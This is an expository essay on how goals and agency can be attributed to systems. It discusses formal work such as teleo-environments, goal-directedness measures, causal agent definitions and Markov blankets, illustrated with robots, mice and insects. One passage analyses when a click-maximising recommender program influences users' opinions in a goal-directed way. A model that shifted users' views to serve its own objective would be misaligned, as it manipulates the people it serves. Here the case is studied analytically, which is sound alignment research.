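They call their representation of behaviour a *transducer*. At each step, a transducer produces an output, possibly at random, and receives an input. It then becomes another transducer, which depends on both and represents how the system would behave from then on. For example, a berry robot with a full scoop is a different transducer from the same robot with an empty one, because it will respond differently to the sight of the gate. A transducer describes a system's complete policy but not its internal workings.

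A *teleo-environment* is a transducer that receives the system's actions and produces the system's sensor readings. At each step it also produces a signal, hidden from the system, that indicates success or no success. The system's supposed goal is for success to occur at least once. If no policy would make this more likely than the system's own does, the theorist may say that the system believes it is in that environment and wants that kind of success. The environment can be entirely unlike the real one, since it represents only what the theorist takes the system to believe.

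Every policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, because all policies do equally badly in one where success never occurs, as with the zero reward. McGregor and colleagues therefore also consider a stricter condition, that the policy must be the *only* optimal one. The attributed beliefs and goal then fully determine what the system does. They prove that a policy meets this condition for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it involves no randomness.

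A policy that involves chance can't meet the condition. If a robot tosses a coin to choose between left and right, its chance of success is the average of the chances it would have by always going left and by always going right at that point. So at least one of those two policies does at least as well as tossing the coin.

The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), gives a proof for deterministic policies that constructs a suitable teleo-environment. This environment produces sensor readings at random. At each step, the chance of success is three-quarters if the system has so far done exactly what the policy would do, and zero after any departure.

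A system that follows the policy will eventually succeed with probability 1. A system with any other policy will act differently after some series of readings, and that series might come up before the system has succeeded. Suppose the sensor has two possible readings, and a system takes a different third action after one particular pair of them. That pair comes up a quarter of the time, and 1 run in 64 has no success in the first three steps. The system therefore fails with probability at least 1/256, which makes it worse than one that follows the policy.

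This construction works for both a squirrel, if its behaviour is deterministic, and a stone that never does anything. We could say the stone believes the slightest movement would ruin its chances forever. Dennett dismissed a similar story about a lectern because it added nothing to our ability to predict what the lectern would do. McGregor and colleagues also doubt that such an attribution would be much use for explaining a real agent. But their theorem means we can't identify something as an agent just by showing that its behaviour is the best way to achieve some goal.

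### Acting as if success has not happened yet

If we attribute beliefs to a system, we expect them to change sensibly as it learns more. *Bayesian filtering*, the standard method for updating beliefs about a changing situation, revises the probability of each possible hidden state after every observation. McGregor and colleagues show that an optimal system can always be described as updating in this way, except that it must also assume that it has not yet succeeded, even though it may have.

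In their example, an agent's first step either succeeds, which puts it in environment X, or fails, which puts it in environment Y. The agent can't tell X and Y apart. To succeed again, it needs to take action A in X and action B in Y. Suppose the probability of X is 0.9.

The agent should take action B. If it is in X, it has already achieved its goal, so its choice matters only if it is in Y. Assuming the right action always works, A would give it a 0.9 chance of succeeding at least once, while B makes success certain.

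An outside observer who knew the setup would still think the agent was probably in X, but the agent acts as if it were sure it was in Y. McGregor and colleagues call this way of updating *value-laden filtering*, because the beliefs we attribute to the agent depend partly on its goal.

The agent's choice of B has another explanation. The companion paper shows that we can always redefine success so that it occurs at most once, without changing any policy's chance of achieving it. Under that definition, the agent updates its beliefs in the ordinary way and thinks it is probably in X, but it has nothing left to gain there. We can't determine from behaviour alone whether the agent is sure that it is in Y or thinks Y is unlikely but the only case worth acting on.

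Limited memory can prevent even value-laden filtering. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who needs to take the second of many identical exits but can't remember whether she has passed any. For a driver with no memory, the only optimal policy is to toss a coin at every exit, which gives her a one in four chance of taking the right one. After passing the first exit, a driver who updated her beliefs would take the next one, but this driver tosses the coin again. To explain her behaviour, we need to know how much she can remember.

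McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't establish which of the permissible attributions are better, or explain why the intentional stance is more useful for some systems than for others. They suspect that the answer lies in limits such as the driver's. The framework also can't distinguish between beliefs that are true in exactly the same situations. For example, someone may believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without having any belief about the square of that number, but the belief that the square is 49 would correspond to the same teleo-environment.

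### Ranking the explanations

Before this work, *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposed a way to compare two descriptions of a system. One describes it as a *device*, which maps inputs directly to outputs, and the other as an *agent*, which optimises some function. The method uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from the system's behaviour, and the paper illustrates it with an object moving around a simple grid.

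If the object always moves right, a one-line rule describes it as a device. If it reaches the same corner from many starting points and goes around walls, a direct rule may have to list many different moves, while a description of it as an agent can name the corner. This is close to Dennett's idea that a real pattern allows a shorter description. However, the probability of each description depends on how plausible we considered it beforehand. McGregor and colleagues see their theorem as a challenge to this approach, because every deterministic device also has a description as an agent.

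Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has proposed a definition based on program length. We generate programs at random, with shorter ones more likely, and calculate the chance that one would achieve a given goal at least as well as the system we are studying. If the chance is 1 in 2^100, the system scores 100 bits. The goal is then a good explanation of the system's behaviour only if a program much shorter than 100 bits can state it.

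This rules out Armstrong and Mindermann's strange explanations. Every program does equally well by the zero reward, so that reward gets no credit as an explanation. A reward for doing exactly what the system does takes about as long to state as the system's policy. If we reverse the system's goal, almost any random program will do at least as well as the system. But the definition rules these explanations out by assuming that agents are good at getting what they want, which is itself a normative assumption. It also helps little with the berry robots. A slightly shorter program for "red things" than for "ripe berries" seems a poor reason to conclude that the robots want red things.

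### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's emphasis on prediction into a numerical measure. In its main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. To find out how well the goal of getting cheese predicts this behaviour, we need to know what a mouse with that goal would do.

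A mouse could want cheese and be better or worse at getting it. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, so that they assume nothing else about the mouse. They then choose whichever of these policies best predicts what the mouse does, and compare its predictions with random guessing. The resulting measure is called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG:

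MEG_U(π) = max over q in Q_U of E_π[ Σ_D ( log q(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

The *utility function* U assigns each outcome a number based on how well it meets the goal, and π is the mouse's actual policy. Q_U contains the most random policy for each level of success. The sum is over the decisions D, where Pa_D is whatever directly influences a decision and |D| is the number of options it has. E_π is the average over what the mouse actually does.

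The best prediction for this mouse is that it will go toward the cheese 80% of the time. The average log probability of the mouse's moves under this prediction is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0.

A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the score measures how unlikely it is that a mouse's level of success is an accident. They suggest that we could make the score negative when an agent does worse than chance. This would distinguish a goal from its opposite, but only if we assume that agents usually do better than chance at their own goals.

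The measure also gives every deterministic policy the maximum score if the goal can be about the mouse's own movements, much as every deterministic policy has its own teleo-environment. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing in advance which variables the goal can concern, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. This choice greatly affects the score, and would be part of what Abel and colleagues call a reference frame.

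MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions are connected to a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system must score at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. A berry robot's movements affect how often the station copies it only through what it delivers, so it can never score higher for getting copied than for some goal about deliveries. This gives us a reason to stop before reproduction in the series from red things to copies, but the same reasoning favours whatever comes earliest, which is the robot's own movements.

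One of their experiments shows a similar preference for narrow goals. An agent on a grid of 4 by 10 squares has to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it toward the edge. The experimenters enlarged the goal area from one square to as many as four in each direction from the corner and computed the best policy each time. As the task became easier, these policies scored lower for the reward function that had produced them, but the highest score found in a search over utility functions stayed high. The agents were heading for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the full one. The best-scoring goal therefore need not be the one the designer used to produce the policy.

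### A mouse with no cheese

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure can be objective. They first imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a grid where there is none. No policy can get it any cheese, so wandering at random is as good as any other. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it counts every agent as goal-directed toward anything it can't affect.

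The formula gives this mouse a score of 0 because every policy gets it the same amount of cheese. The only policy in Q_U is therefore the completely random one, which predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score here, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed. This seems to misread the scale. A score of 0 means the mouse's behaviour provides no evidence that it wants cheese, and MacDermott and colleagues say explicitly that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of goals.

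But the example does reveal a different weakness, which is that the score doesn't account for false beliefs. A hungry mouse might search every corner of the grid where it had found cheese before. We would naturally say that it wanted cheese and wrongly believed there was some, but its score for cheese would still be 0. A teleo-environment can represent this false belief, but once we can attribute any belief we like, we can explain any deterministic behaviour.

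Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the cheese with a black hole, which the mouse will fall into whichever way it goes. They think the score depends on how we formalise the example. If the goal is only to end up in the black hole, the score is again 0, since all policies achieve this equally. So the measure doesn't attribute a goal to a mouse that can't help reaching it. If we also record how soon the mouse gets there, and one route is quicker, a mouse that takes it can score above 0 for arriving early.

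Their strongest objection concerns how finely we describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Adding a condition to a goal doesn't change the score if the condition holds in every case we observe. We can try to tell the goals apart by varying the conditions, but the berry robots show why this may not be enough.

Suppose one in ten of the red objects in the yard is now a plastic ball, and a robot fetches every red object it meets. It scores 0.69 per object for the goal of fetching red things. For the goal of fetching ripe berries, let fetching a berry be worth 1, fetching a ball −1 and leaving the object alone 0. If we assume that the robot can tell balls from berries, fetching the balls counts against this goal, and the score falls to 0.37. If we assume that it can't, fetching everything is the best it can do, and the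 score is 0.69 again, the same as for fetching red things. The robot's behaviour is the same under both assumptions, so we need to know what it can distinguish before we can use its behaviour to decide between the goals.

One response is to measure abilities separately. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who first test what an agent can do in controlled tasks and then compare its behaviour with the best that those abilities allow. This would help if the robot sorted balls from berries in some other task. But if it failed there too, that could be because it couldn't tell them apart or because it didn't care.

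Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the measure assumes no other agents are responding to the one being measured. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become impractical. They conclude that a score measures only how well a system fits the model we chose for it. This is largely right for the measure they criticise, and MacDermott and colleagues say something similar about the choice of variables. But there may still be a fact about the system's goal, because further evidence might settle which model to use.

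### What opening the robot could add

The theorems show that a system's goal can't be identified from its policy without further assumptions. But a policy covers only how a system responds to inputs through its sensors, so the theorems leave open whether evidence from inside the system could help identify its goal.

Imagine two robots with exactly the same policy. One contains an enormous table that lists what to do after every possible series of camera images. The other has a memory slot with a picture of a berry, and steers toward whatever matches it. No test that uses only the camera could tell the robots apart, but an engineer could do so by opening them. If she replaced the picture with one of a blue token, the second robot would start fetching blue tokens. This is evidence against the explanation that the robot wants nothing and has a planner that would produce the same behaviour whatever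 its goal. The engineer could also check whether anything in the robot's network changes when the camera sees a plastic ball instead of a berry. If nothing does, the robot can't tell them apart, and fetching the ball doesn't count against the goal of ripe berries. (Researchers have tried to find goals inside trained networks in similar ways, with mixed results.)

Some ambiguity would remain. Someone could still insist that the slot holds a picture of what the robot most wants to avoid, and that the robot always does the opposite of what would serve its goals. The wiring is the same on either description. To reject the avoidance reading, we have to assume that agents tend to act in ways that promote their goals, which few people would find hard to accept. Deciding what the picture stands for is harder, because it shows something round and red, which could represent ripe berries or anything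 that looks like them.

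## Where the agent ends: boundaries, causes and viability

An engineer who opens a berry robot to look for its goal has already decided what counts as the robot. The metal casing makes that decision easy, but the boundary of a thermostat is less clear. "Thermostat" could mean the box on the wall, the box and the heater it controls, or the whole heating system and the room. Abel and colleagues argue that each of the four conditions on agency they adapt from Barandiaran and colleagues requires a similar choice. They conclude that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame, which is made up of these four choices.

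Abel and colleagues begin with the agent's boundary. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what she is doing, the stick can be part of what she acts and observes with, or just an object in her hand. A learning program has the same ambiguity. Its boundary could include a whole neural network and the random number generator that feeds it, or only the network's last few layers. Abel and colleagues cite Jiang's result that even the program's optimal policy can change with the boundary.

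An agent must also be the source of its actions. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. In harder cases, we need a causal model to tell, and whether we find an agent in it can depend on which variables we included.

The next condition is having a goal. We could say that a broken thermostat that sets the room to 20° whatever happens has the goal of doing so, and that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Behaviour alone doesn't rule out such goals, so we need another principle to determine which ones are meaningful.

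Finally, an agent adapts. A working thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. We could say that it adapts, because its output changes with the input, or that it never adapts, because it always follows the same rule. Abel and other colleagues had proved more generally in 2023 that any policy counts as adaptive or not depending on which changes in behaviour we decide to count.

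Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument, and they acknowledge that they neither define a frame exactly nor prove that agency depends on one. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but that doesn't follow from there being several frames. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground, but both speeds are facts, and physics has a rule for converting one into the other. Similarly, people who disagree about whether a thermostat adapts can agree about everything it does and would do. They are using "adapts" to ask different questions, each of which has a definite answer.

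The boundary may be a case of this too, since a woman and a woman with a stick are two systems with different abilities. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say their argument doesn't depend on the boundary alone. But most of their claims concern "nearly all" or "many" systems, while their conclusion covers every system. To show that a bacterium's agency is arbitrary, they would need two equally good frames, one in which it is an agent and one in which it isn't. They leave open which principles for choosing frames are defensible, and suggest that predictive power might be one. If some principle proved better than the rest, the choice of frame would no longer be arbitrary.

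The argument is strongest for goals. One person might say that the berry robots want red things, and another that they want ripe berries. Both are answering the same question, and no rule converts one answer into the other.

### Systems that would have adapted

On the causal definition from Kenton and colleagues, an agent is a system that would have adapted its policy if its actions had influenced the world differently. This is meant to exclude things that serve a purpose by luck. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not have been a different size if the pipe had been wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would have chosen another price if it had known that its customers cared less about price.

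Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so one time in four the mouse slips to the side it didn't choose. Its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times in four, these chances are reversed, and a mouse that is after the cheese will learn to choose left. The change has to last for many trials, because a single unusual slip gives the mouse no opportunity to adapt.

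Another experiment can show which outcome the mouse wants for its own sake. The experimenter breaks the link between position and cheese, perhaps by handing out cheese at random regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then ignores changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. The method labels the cheese as the goal because nothing further along in the model explains why the mouse adapts. If we added the mouse's hunger to the model, the method might label that as the goal instead. Kenton and colleagues accept that when a model leaves out the real goal, the method labels whatever leads directly to that goal.

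A thermostat alone is not an agent on this definition. Suppose someone replaces its heater with a cooler that works from the same switch. If the thermostat is set to 20° and the room is at 17°, it switches the cooler on and leaves it on as the room gets colder. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would have made a thermostat that switched on when the room was too warm. So the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

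A finished network is in the same position. Suppose engineers train a network to steer a cart and then fix its connections. If someone later reverses the steering, the network will keep turning the way that used to work, although it would have learned to turn the other way if it had been trained on the reversed cart. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent and that the policy it produces, in general, is not.

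By the same reasoning, the agent in the berry yard is larger than any single robot. If someone crossed the wires to every robot's wheels, each robot would steer away from berries for as long as it ran, but after enough rounds of copying the population would steer toward them again. If the station copied robots at random, the population would stop adapting to anything that affected deliveries. The test therefore identifies copying as the goal if the model includes copying, and deliveries if the model ends there. The measure of goal-directedness from MacDermott and colleagues favoured the earliest event in this series, while the causal test favours the latest event included in the model.

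### Who does the adapting

Kenton and colleagues present it as a discovery that simple agents derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. This is close to the view that selection fixes goals. However, the process may no longer exist. If the engineers who trained the cart's network have closed their laboratory, nothing will retrain the network when the steering changes. The engineers would once have trained it differently if the steering had been different. This helps explain why the cart turns as it does, but doesn't show that the network is now trying to get anywhere.

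Ryan Carey raised a related worry in a comment on an AI Alignment Forum post about Kenton and colleagues' paper. To apply the definition to a physical system, we must know which part of it is the policy and which parts represent the effects of its actions. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He suspected that such questions have no objectively right answers. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, replied that humans would have evolved a different reflex in a different environment, so the one we have shows "an agentic decision by evolution". He thought a thermostat gets its agency from its designers in the same way. He suggested calling systems that are agentic in themselves "proper agents". Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again,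 but the ant probably would not. Everitt described these thoughts as half-developed.

The phrase "decision by evolution" is hard to take literally, because the theorem behind the causal method assumes that agents always choose the best available policy. Selection does not guarantee this, as the case of Dennett's castrated snails showed.

The idea of a proper agent also depends on what we mean by a policy. If a policy is the full rule for acting after any sequence of inputs, the mouse on the ice never changes its policy, because it always follows a rule it was born with, such as "try both sides and repeat what works". It counts as adapting only if a policy is the rule it follows within one trial, which is how Kenton and colleagues treat it. The same applies to a trained language model. If someone tells it that two buttons have been swapped, it may press the other one, though none of its connections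 has changed.

Abel and colleagues describe this ambiguity about adaptation, but neither meaning of "policy" makes the thermostat more adaptive than the mouse. The mouse adapts to the new ice under one meaning and not the other, while the thermostat doesn't adapt to the cooler under either.

The number of agents in a system, and their goals, can also depend on how detailed the model of it is. One common kind of learning program has a critic, which rates each action by predicting the reward it will bring, and an actor, which uses those ratings to choose actions. In a detailed model of such a program, Kenton and colleagues find two agents. The actor's goal is to get a high rating from the critic, and the critic's goal is to rate accurately, so neither has the reward itself as its goal. A coarser model has a single agent, which does try to influence the reward. In the discussion of their post,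 Kenton wrote that he expected the presence of some agent to survive such changes in detail, but not the number of agents or their goals. He had no results to confirm this.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) avoids questions about a machine's creation by looking only at the finished machine. It asks whether we can consistently interpret the machine's internal states as beliefs about a POMDP, a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world. The machine's origins then don't matter, but its real environment matters only in part. Even a machine with no outputs can be consistently interpreted as influencing the world, although its "actions" exist only in the interpretation.

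### Boundaries made of statistics

Abel and colleagues mention the *Markov blanket* as one way to make a boundary exact. It is a set of variables that statistically separates two other sets. Once we know the state of the blanket, learning about one side gives us no more information about the other. In a row of falling dominoes, if we know whether the tenth fell, learning whether the ninth fell doesn't help us predict whether the eleventh will. An animal's blanket would consist of its senses and movements, since the world affects the animal through its senses and the animal affects the world by moving.

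A boundary of this kind is hard to find even for a berry robot, although it seems to be one that nobody has to choose. The obvious blanket is the current camera image and wheel movement. But if the robot remembers a berry it passed a minute ago, its memory holds information about the yard that is in neither. We could put the whole history of images and movements into the blanket instead. That would still leave out information about the yard that never passed through the robot's own camera, which its network carries because it comes from robots selected for succeeding where berries were red.

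Another objection is that a statistical boundary, such as a Markov blanket, need not be an agent's boundary. In a row of dominoes, the tenth separates those before it from those after it, but the later dominoes are not an agent. A cell makes and repairs its membrane, whereas a Markov blanket is only a relation between variables in somebody's model. It can exist even where nothing maintains a boundary, and different variables would give different blankets. Those who use Markov blankets to describe living things can add that what is inside must also keep itself within a range of states in which it survives. This is a reasonable addition, but then the added requirement, rather than the blanket, distinguishes a cell from a row of dominoes.

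### Information that keeps a system going

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a way to measure how much a system's connection with its surroundings helps it survive. If we take many birds that remember where they hid food and swap them between forests, their memories will no longer match the hiding places, and more of them will die within a year than if we had left them alone. If we swap rocks between fields, they will be just as intact a year later. A hurricane depends on heat flowing from warm sea to cold air, but if we move it to another warm sea under cold air, it will be in much the same state after an hour. The birds' information about their forests therefore helps them survive, while rocks and hurricanes gain almost nothing from any match with their surroundings.

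To make this exact, they need a *viability function*, which says how far a system still exists. They use the negative of its entropy, where entropy measures how widely probability is spread over the system's possible states:

V(p) = Σ p(x) log p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x. By one estimate, the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium have about 2^46,000,000 possible arrangements for every one that makes a living bacterium. If the probability is spread widely, the bacterium is almost certainly dead. The value of the information is the viability after some time τ in the normal case, minus the viability after the same time when we have scrambled the correlations:

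ΔV = V(normal, τ) − V(scrambled, τ)

This value can be negative. A mutant bacterium that sensed food and swam away from it would do better with its information scrambled.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert then scramble only part of the information, to find the least a system needs to stay equally viable. In their model, food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row. The agent starts in the middle and knows exactly where the food is, which takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But it can eat food that is one place away, so it gains nothing from distinguishing the three middle places. It needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. That takes about 1.37 bits, which they call meaningful. The other 0.95 bits do not affect its survival.

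*Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) applies the measure to a simulated forager, using its expected lifetime as viability. A little sensor noise did no harm, but once the information fell below a certain threshold, every further bit lost affected the forager's ability to survive.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted a measure that relied neither on a goal assigned by a scientist nor on natural selection. They reject selected functions because these depend on a system's past and apply only to things that have undergone selection. (*The Natural Philosophy of Economic Information* tries to fit their measure back into an evolutionary account.) They acknowledge that a researcher still has to choose what counts as the system, how long to wait, and the starting distribution, which is how likely each combination of system and surroundings is at the outset. The researcher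 also supplies the viability function. They defend this by saying that a system has to exist to achieve almost any goal, and that it may be possible to derive the function from the system's own dynamics.

These choices can change whether a signal counts as meaningful. Scrambling a berry robot's camera signal for one trip won't make the robot fall apart, so the signal is meaningless over a few minutes. It is meaningful over a whole round, because a robot that delivers nothing is likely to be erased.

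The starting distribution raises a problem about Swampman, who appears with an exact memory of where his double keeps the bread. His memory carries information if we compare him with other people in their own kitchens, but not if we compare him with everything else that lightning might have made in a swamp, because then the match with the kitchen is a coincidence. Correlation is a property of a whole class of cases, and we can't say which class Swampman belongs to without deciding whether his origin matters. Choosing a starting distribution therefore involves a judgment about history, which the choice was supposed to leave out.

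The viability function matters most for goals. A bird that sees a snake near her eggs and dies attacking it would have lived longer if she had not known where the snake was. If viability is measured by her survival, this information has negative value, like that of the bacterium that swims away from food. Choosing a different function would avoid this, but then we would be deciding the bird's purpose ourselves. *A Role for Bottom-Up Synthetic Cells in the Internet of Bio-Nano Things?* describes researchers doing this with synthetic cells. These cells are not alive, so the researchers set the goal themselves, replacing survival with a predefined task such as producing a toxin that kills cancer cells. The rest of the calculation is similar.

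Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the system, timescale and starting distribution that give the most meaningful information. This is the kind of principle for selecting frames that Abel and colleagues ask for. That principle would still not separate red things from ripe berries, because in the berry yard they are the same objects. Any scrambling that removed the robot's information about one would also remove its information about the other.

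### Goals in a self-model

We apply all these methods from outside the agent, but we could instead start with the agent's own predictions. Suppose an agent's model of the world includes a model of itself. We could define its goals as the events this self-model predicts will probably happen, but only because the agent will act to bring them about. A woman going to Leeds tomorrow expects to be there by noon, and knows she won't be unless she catches a train, so arriving by noon is one of her goals. She also expects the sun to rise, but that isn't one of her goals because it doesn't depend on her.

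One advantage of this definition is that the self-model determines what belongs to the agent, so it may include Bohr's stick while the agent is feeling her way with it and exclude it once she puts it down. The definition also avoids the regress that arises if having a goal means ascribing one to oneself, because the model predicts events in the world and need not contain any belief about what the agent wants.

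But the woman also expects to arrive tired. Her tiredness is likely and will happen only if she travels, so by this definition it is one of her goals. The definition can't exclude side effects that an agent foresees. It also leaves out long shots, since someone who buys a lottery ticket doesn't expect to win.

The causal test can help with both. If the train is cancelled, the woman will look for a bus. If she gets an unusually comfortable seat, she won't do anything to make sure she is still tired. Kenton and colleagues use adaptation in this way to separate the influences a system aims at from incidental ones. We could therefore amend the definition so that an agent's goals are the events it predicts it would adjust its actions to bring about. A gambler who would buy her ticket elsewhere if the usual shop were shut then has winning as a goal. Catching the train also still counts, until we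 ask whether the woman would bother if it no longer went to Leeds. The amended definition, though, depends mostly on the agent's capacity to adapt, and no longer on how likely the event is.

Kenton and colleagues give an example where a side effect is hard to tell from an aim. A program uses a model of each user to recommend the articles it predicts will get the most clicks, and its recommendations may also change the user's opinions. An earlier analysis had concluded that such a program has no incentive to change them, but Kenton and colleagues show that this depends on how engineers built the user model. If they fitted it to records of how people reacted to past recommendations, a change in how opinions shift would change the predictions and therefore the program's policy. In that case, the program is influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. If the predictions came from some other source,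 the program could show the same articles, but its influence on opinions might be only a side effect.

The self-model doesn't settle which of two matching goals an agent has, either. A more advanced berry robot might predict that the object ahead will be in its scoop if it drives forward. Whether it predicts a ripe berry or a red thing depends on what its model represents, and theories of mental content differ on that.

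### Loops that close on themselves

Another way to find a boundary without an observer is to look for a loop. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Closure of Self-Determining System Based on Causal and Constitutive Relations*, define a self-determining system as one in which causes that arise inside it affect the system itself. They think loops of causes alone can't mark its boundary, because if A causes B and B causes A, we can't say where an action began. They therefore add *constitution*, the relation between a clock and its gears. When the clock changes, some of its parts change at the same moment, so the change in the clock is not a later effect of the change in its parts.

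In their simplest system, a mechanism F turns an input a into a result b. The result then alters two parts, c₀ and c₁, and these parts make up F:

b = F(a), c₀ = G(b), c₁ = H(b), with F constituted by c₀ and c₁

Two loops run from F through b and back to F, one through each part. Everything on the loops is inside the system. The input a is outside because nothing in the system produces it.

A learning robot could fit this description. F would be its network, b would be the result of a movement, and c₀ and c₁ would be two groups of connections that change after each result. A finished network doesn't fit, because nothing it does changes its connections. If engineers are still training a network, the loop passes through their training procedure (G and H), which is then inside the boundary. Kenton and colleagues also find the agent in the training process, though they reach this conclusion in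 a different way.

The mechanism must have two parts. If it had only one, it could change only when that part did, so it could not count as a separate cause of changes in that part. This requirement seems to depend on notation. Ohmura and colleagues allow a single variable to be a list of several numbers, so we could write c₀ and c₁ as one variable, and the loop would no longer qualify. They could reply that the two parts are separate if someone can change one without the other. That may be right, but we would then need a rule for when to count such parts as one variable. Ohmura and colleagues have not yet applied the definition to any particular organism or machine. The definition also covers only where the causes of action arise, not what the action is for.

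Their other paper of that year, *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, takes the boundary as given and examines how an action could begin inside it. It criticises definitions that start from an observer, including Kenton and colleagues' definition, because predicting behaviour is different from finding the mechanism that causes it. It also distinguishes pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating new goals, and a stronger self-determination that philosophers usually have in mind when they discuss free will. A bacterium that swims toward food might only pursue a goal.

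Drawing the boundary more widely can make a system look more independent than it is. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, distinguishes between a network, the network with its training algorithm, and the whole pipeline that designs and trains networks. When an outside algorithm changes the network's connections, the network hasn't modified itself, though the system that combines the two may have. Koch argues that widening the boundary changes which system is being described and gives the original network no new power over itself. In the berry yard, the robots and the station together revise the robots' networks, but no robot revises its own.

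Koch also separates a system's rules from the mechanism that changes them and from the criterion that decides which changes to keep. In ordinary training these are, respectively, the network's connections, the training algorithm and the measure of error. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a program that also rewrites the code it uses to improve itself, but people still set the criteria for selecting among the results. Koch finds no uncontroversial example of a current artificial system that revises its own criterion. Even if one did, accepting the revision would require some criterion. If that was the old criterion, the new one would still depend on a standard the system already had. If it was a different one, we would have to ask where that one came from.

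## Animals whose preferences and reproductive success come apart

Natural selection gave animals their first criteria for what to seek and what to avoid. In the environment where a species evolved, following those criteria usually led to offspring, so we can't tell from an animal's behaviour there whether it is seeking a thing or only the signs of that thing. People have sometimes accidentally changed these environments so that the signs are present but the thing is missing.

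### Beetles on bottles

In September 1981, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz came across male jewel beetles trying to mate with beer bottles at Dongara in Western Australia. Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* describes the species as glossy, golden-brown and about 4 cm long. The females are large and can't fly, and the males fly a metre or two above the ground to look for them.

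The two men then set out four bottles on open ground. Two of the bottles had attracted beetles within half an hour, according to WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013). A total of six males mounted the bottles. No beetle left until someone removed it, and one male stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals.

Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, suggest that the colour of the glass and the light reflecting off its small raised bumps attracted the males. The males were not after beer, because the bottles had long been dry and the beetles didn't gather at the spouts. A male that wanted a female and mistook the bottle for one would behave like this, but so would a male that wanted anything brown, shiny and bumpy. His refusal to leave doesn't settle which he wanted. Nothing he felt after landing made him stop, but that could be because he couldn't tell that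 the bottle wasn't a female or because he didn't care.

### Mayflies on a dry road

Mayflies have a short adult life, in which they swarm, mate and lay eggs on water. Six species near Budapest also swarmed over a dry asphalt road beside a stream, and the females laid their eggs on it. Each female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and any she lays on asphalt die. In *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads*, Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998) investigated what attracted the mayflies to the road.

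They laid sheets of different materials on the road, each 1 m by 2 m, and changed their order at random. Then they counted how many mayflies landed on a 10 cm square of each sheet in 30 seconds. In fourteen counts on one evening, 530 mayflies of one species landed on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminium foil.

Kriska and colleagues also measured how the surfaces reflected light. Light is *polarised* to the extent that its waves vibrate in one direction. A smooth, level surface such as still water reflects light that vibrates mostly horizontally.

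| Surface | Brightness (foil = 100) | Degree of polarisation | Swarming mayflies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23 | 55% | Landed in large numbers |
| Dry asphalt | 26 | 31% | Swarmed and laid eggs |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | 18 | 15% | A few landed |
| Matt black cloth | 24 | 9% | Almost none landed |
| Shiny white plastic | 98 | 8% | Almost none landed |
| Aluminium foil | 100 | 3% | Almost none landed |

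Neither darkness nor shininess alone attracted the mayflies, since they ignored both foil and matt black cloth that was about as dark as the plastic. Smell is an unlikely explanation because the two plastics were the same material, and the test surfaces did not differ in temperature. When the experimenters netted mayflies over the black plastic and released them on another material, the insects flew back, but those released on a second black sheet carried on as before.

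A surface that was both dark and shiny might still have been enough to attract the mayflies, whatever the polarisation of its light. They lost interest when the experimenters held the black sheet upright, so that its reflected light no longer vibrated horizontally, but they may have been responding to the sheet's orientation rather than to the polarisation. Farkas, Száz and colleagues designed a cleaner test, using lamps whose light differs in polarisation but has the same spectrum.

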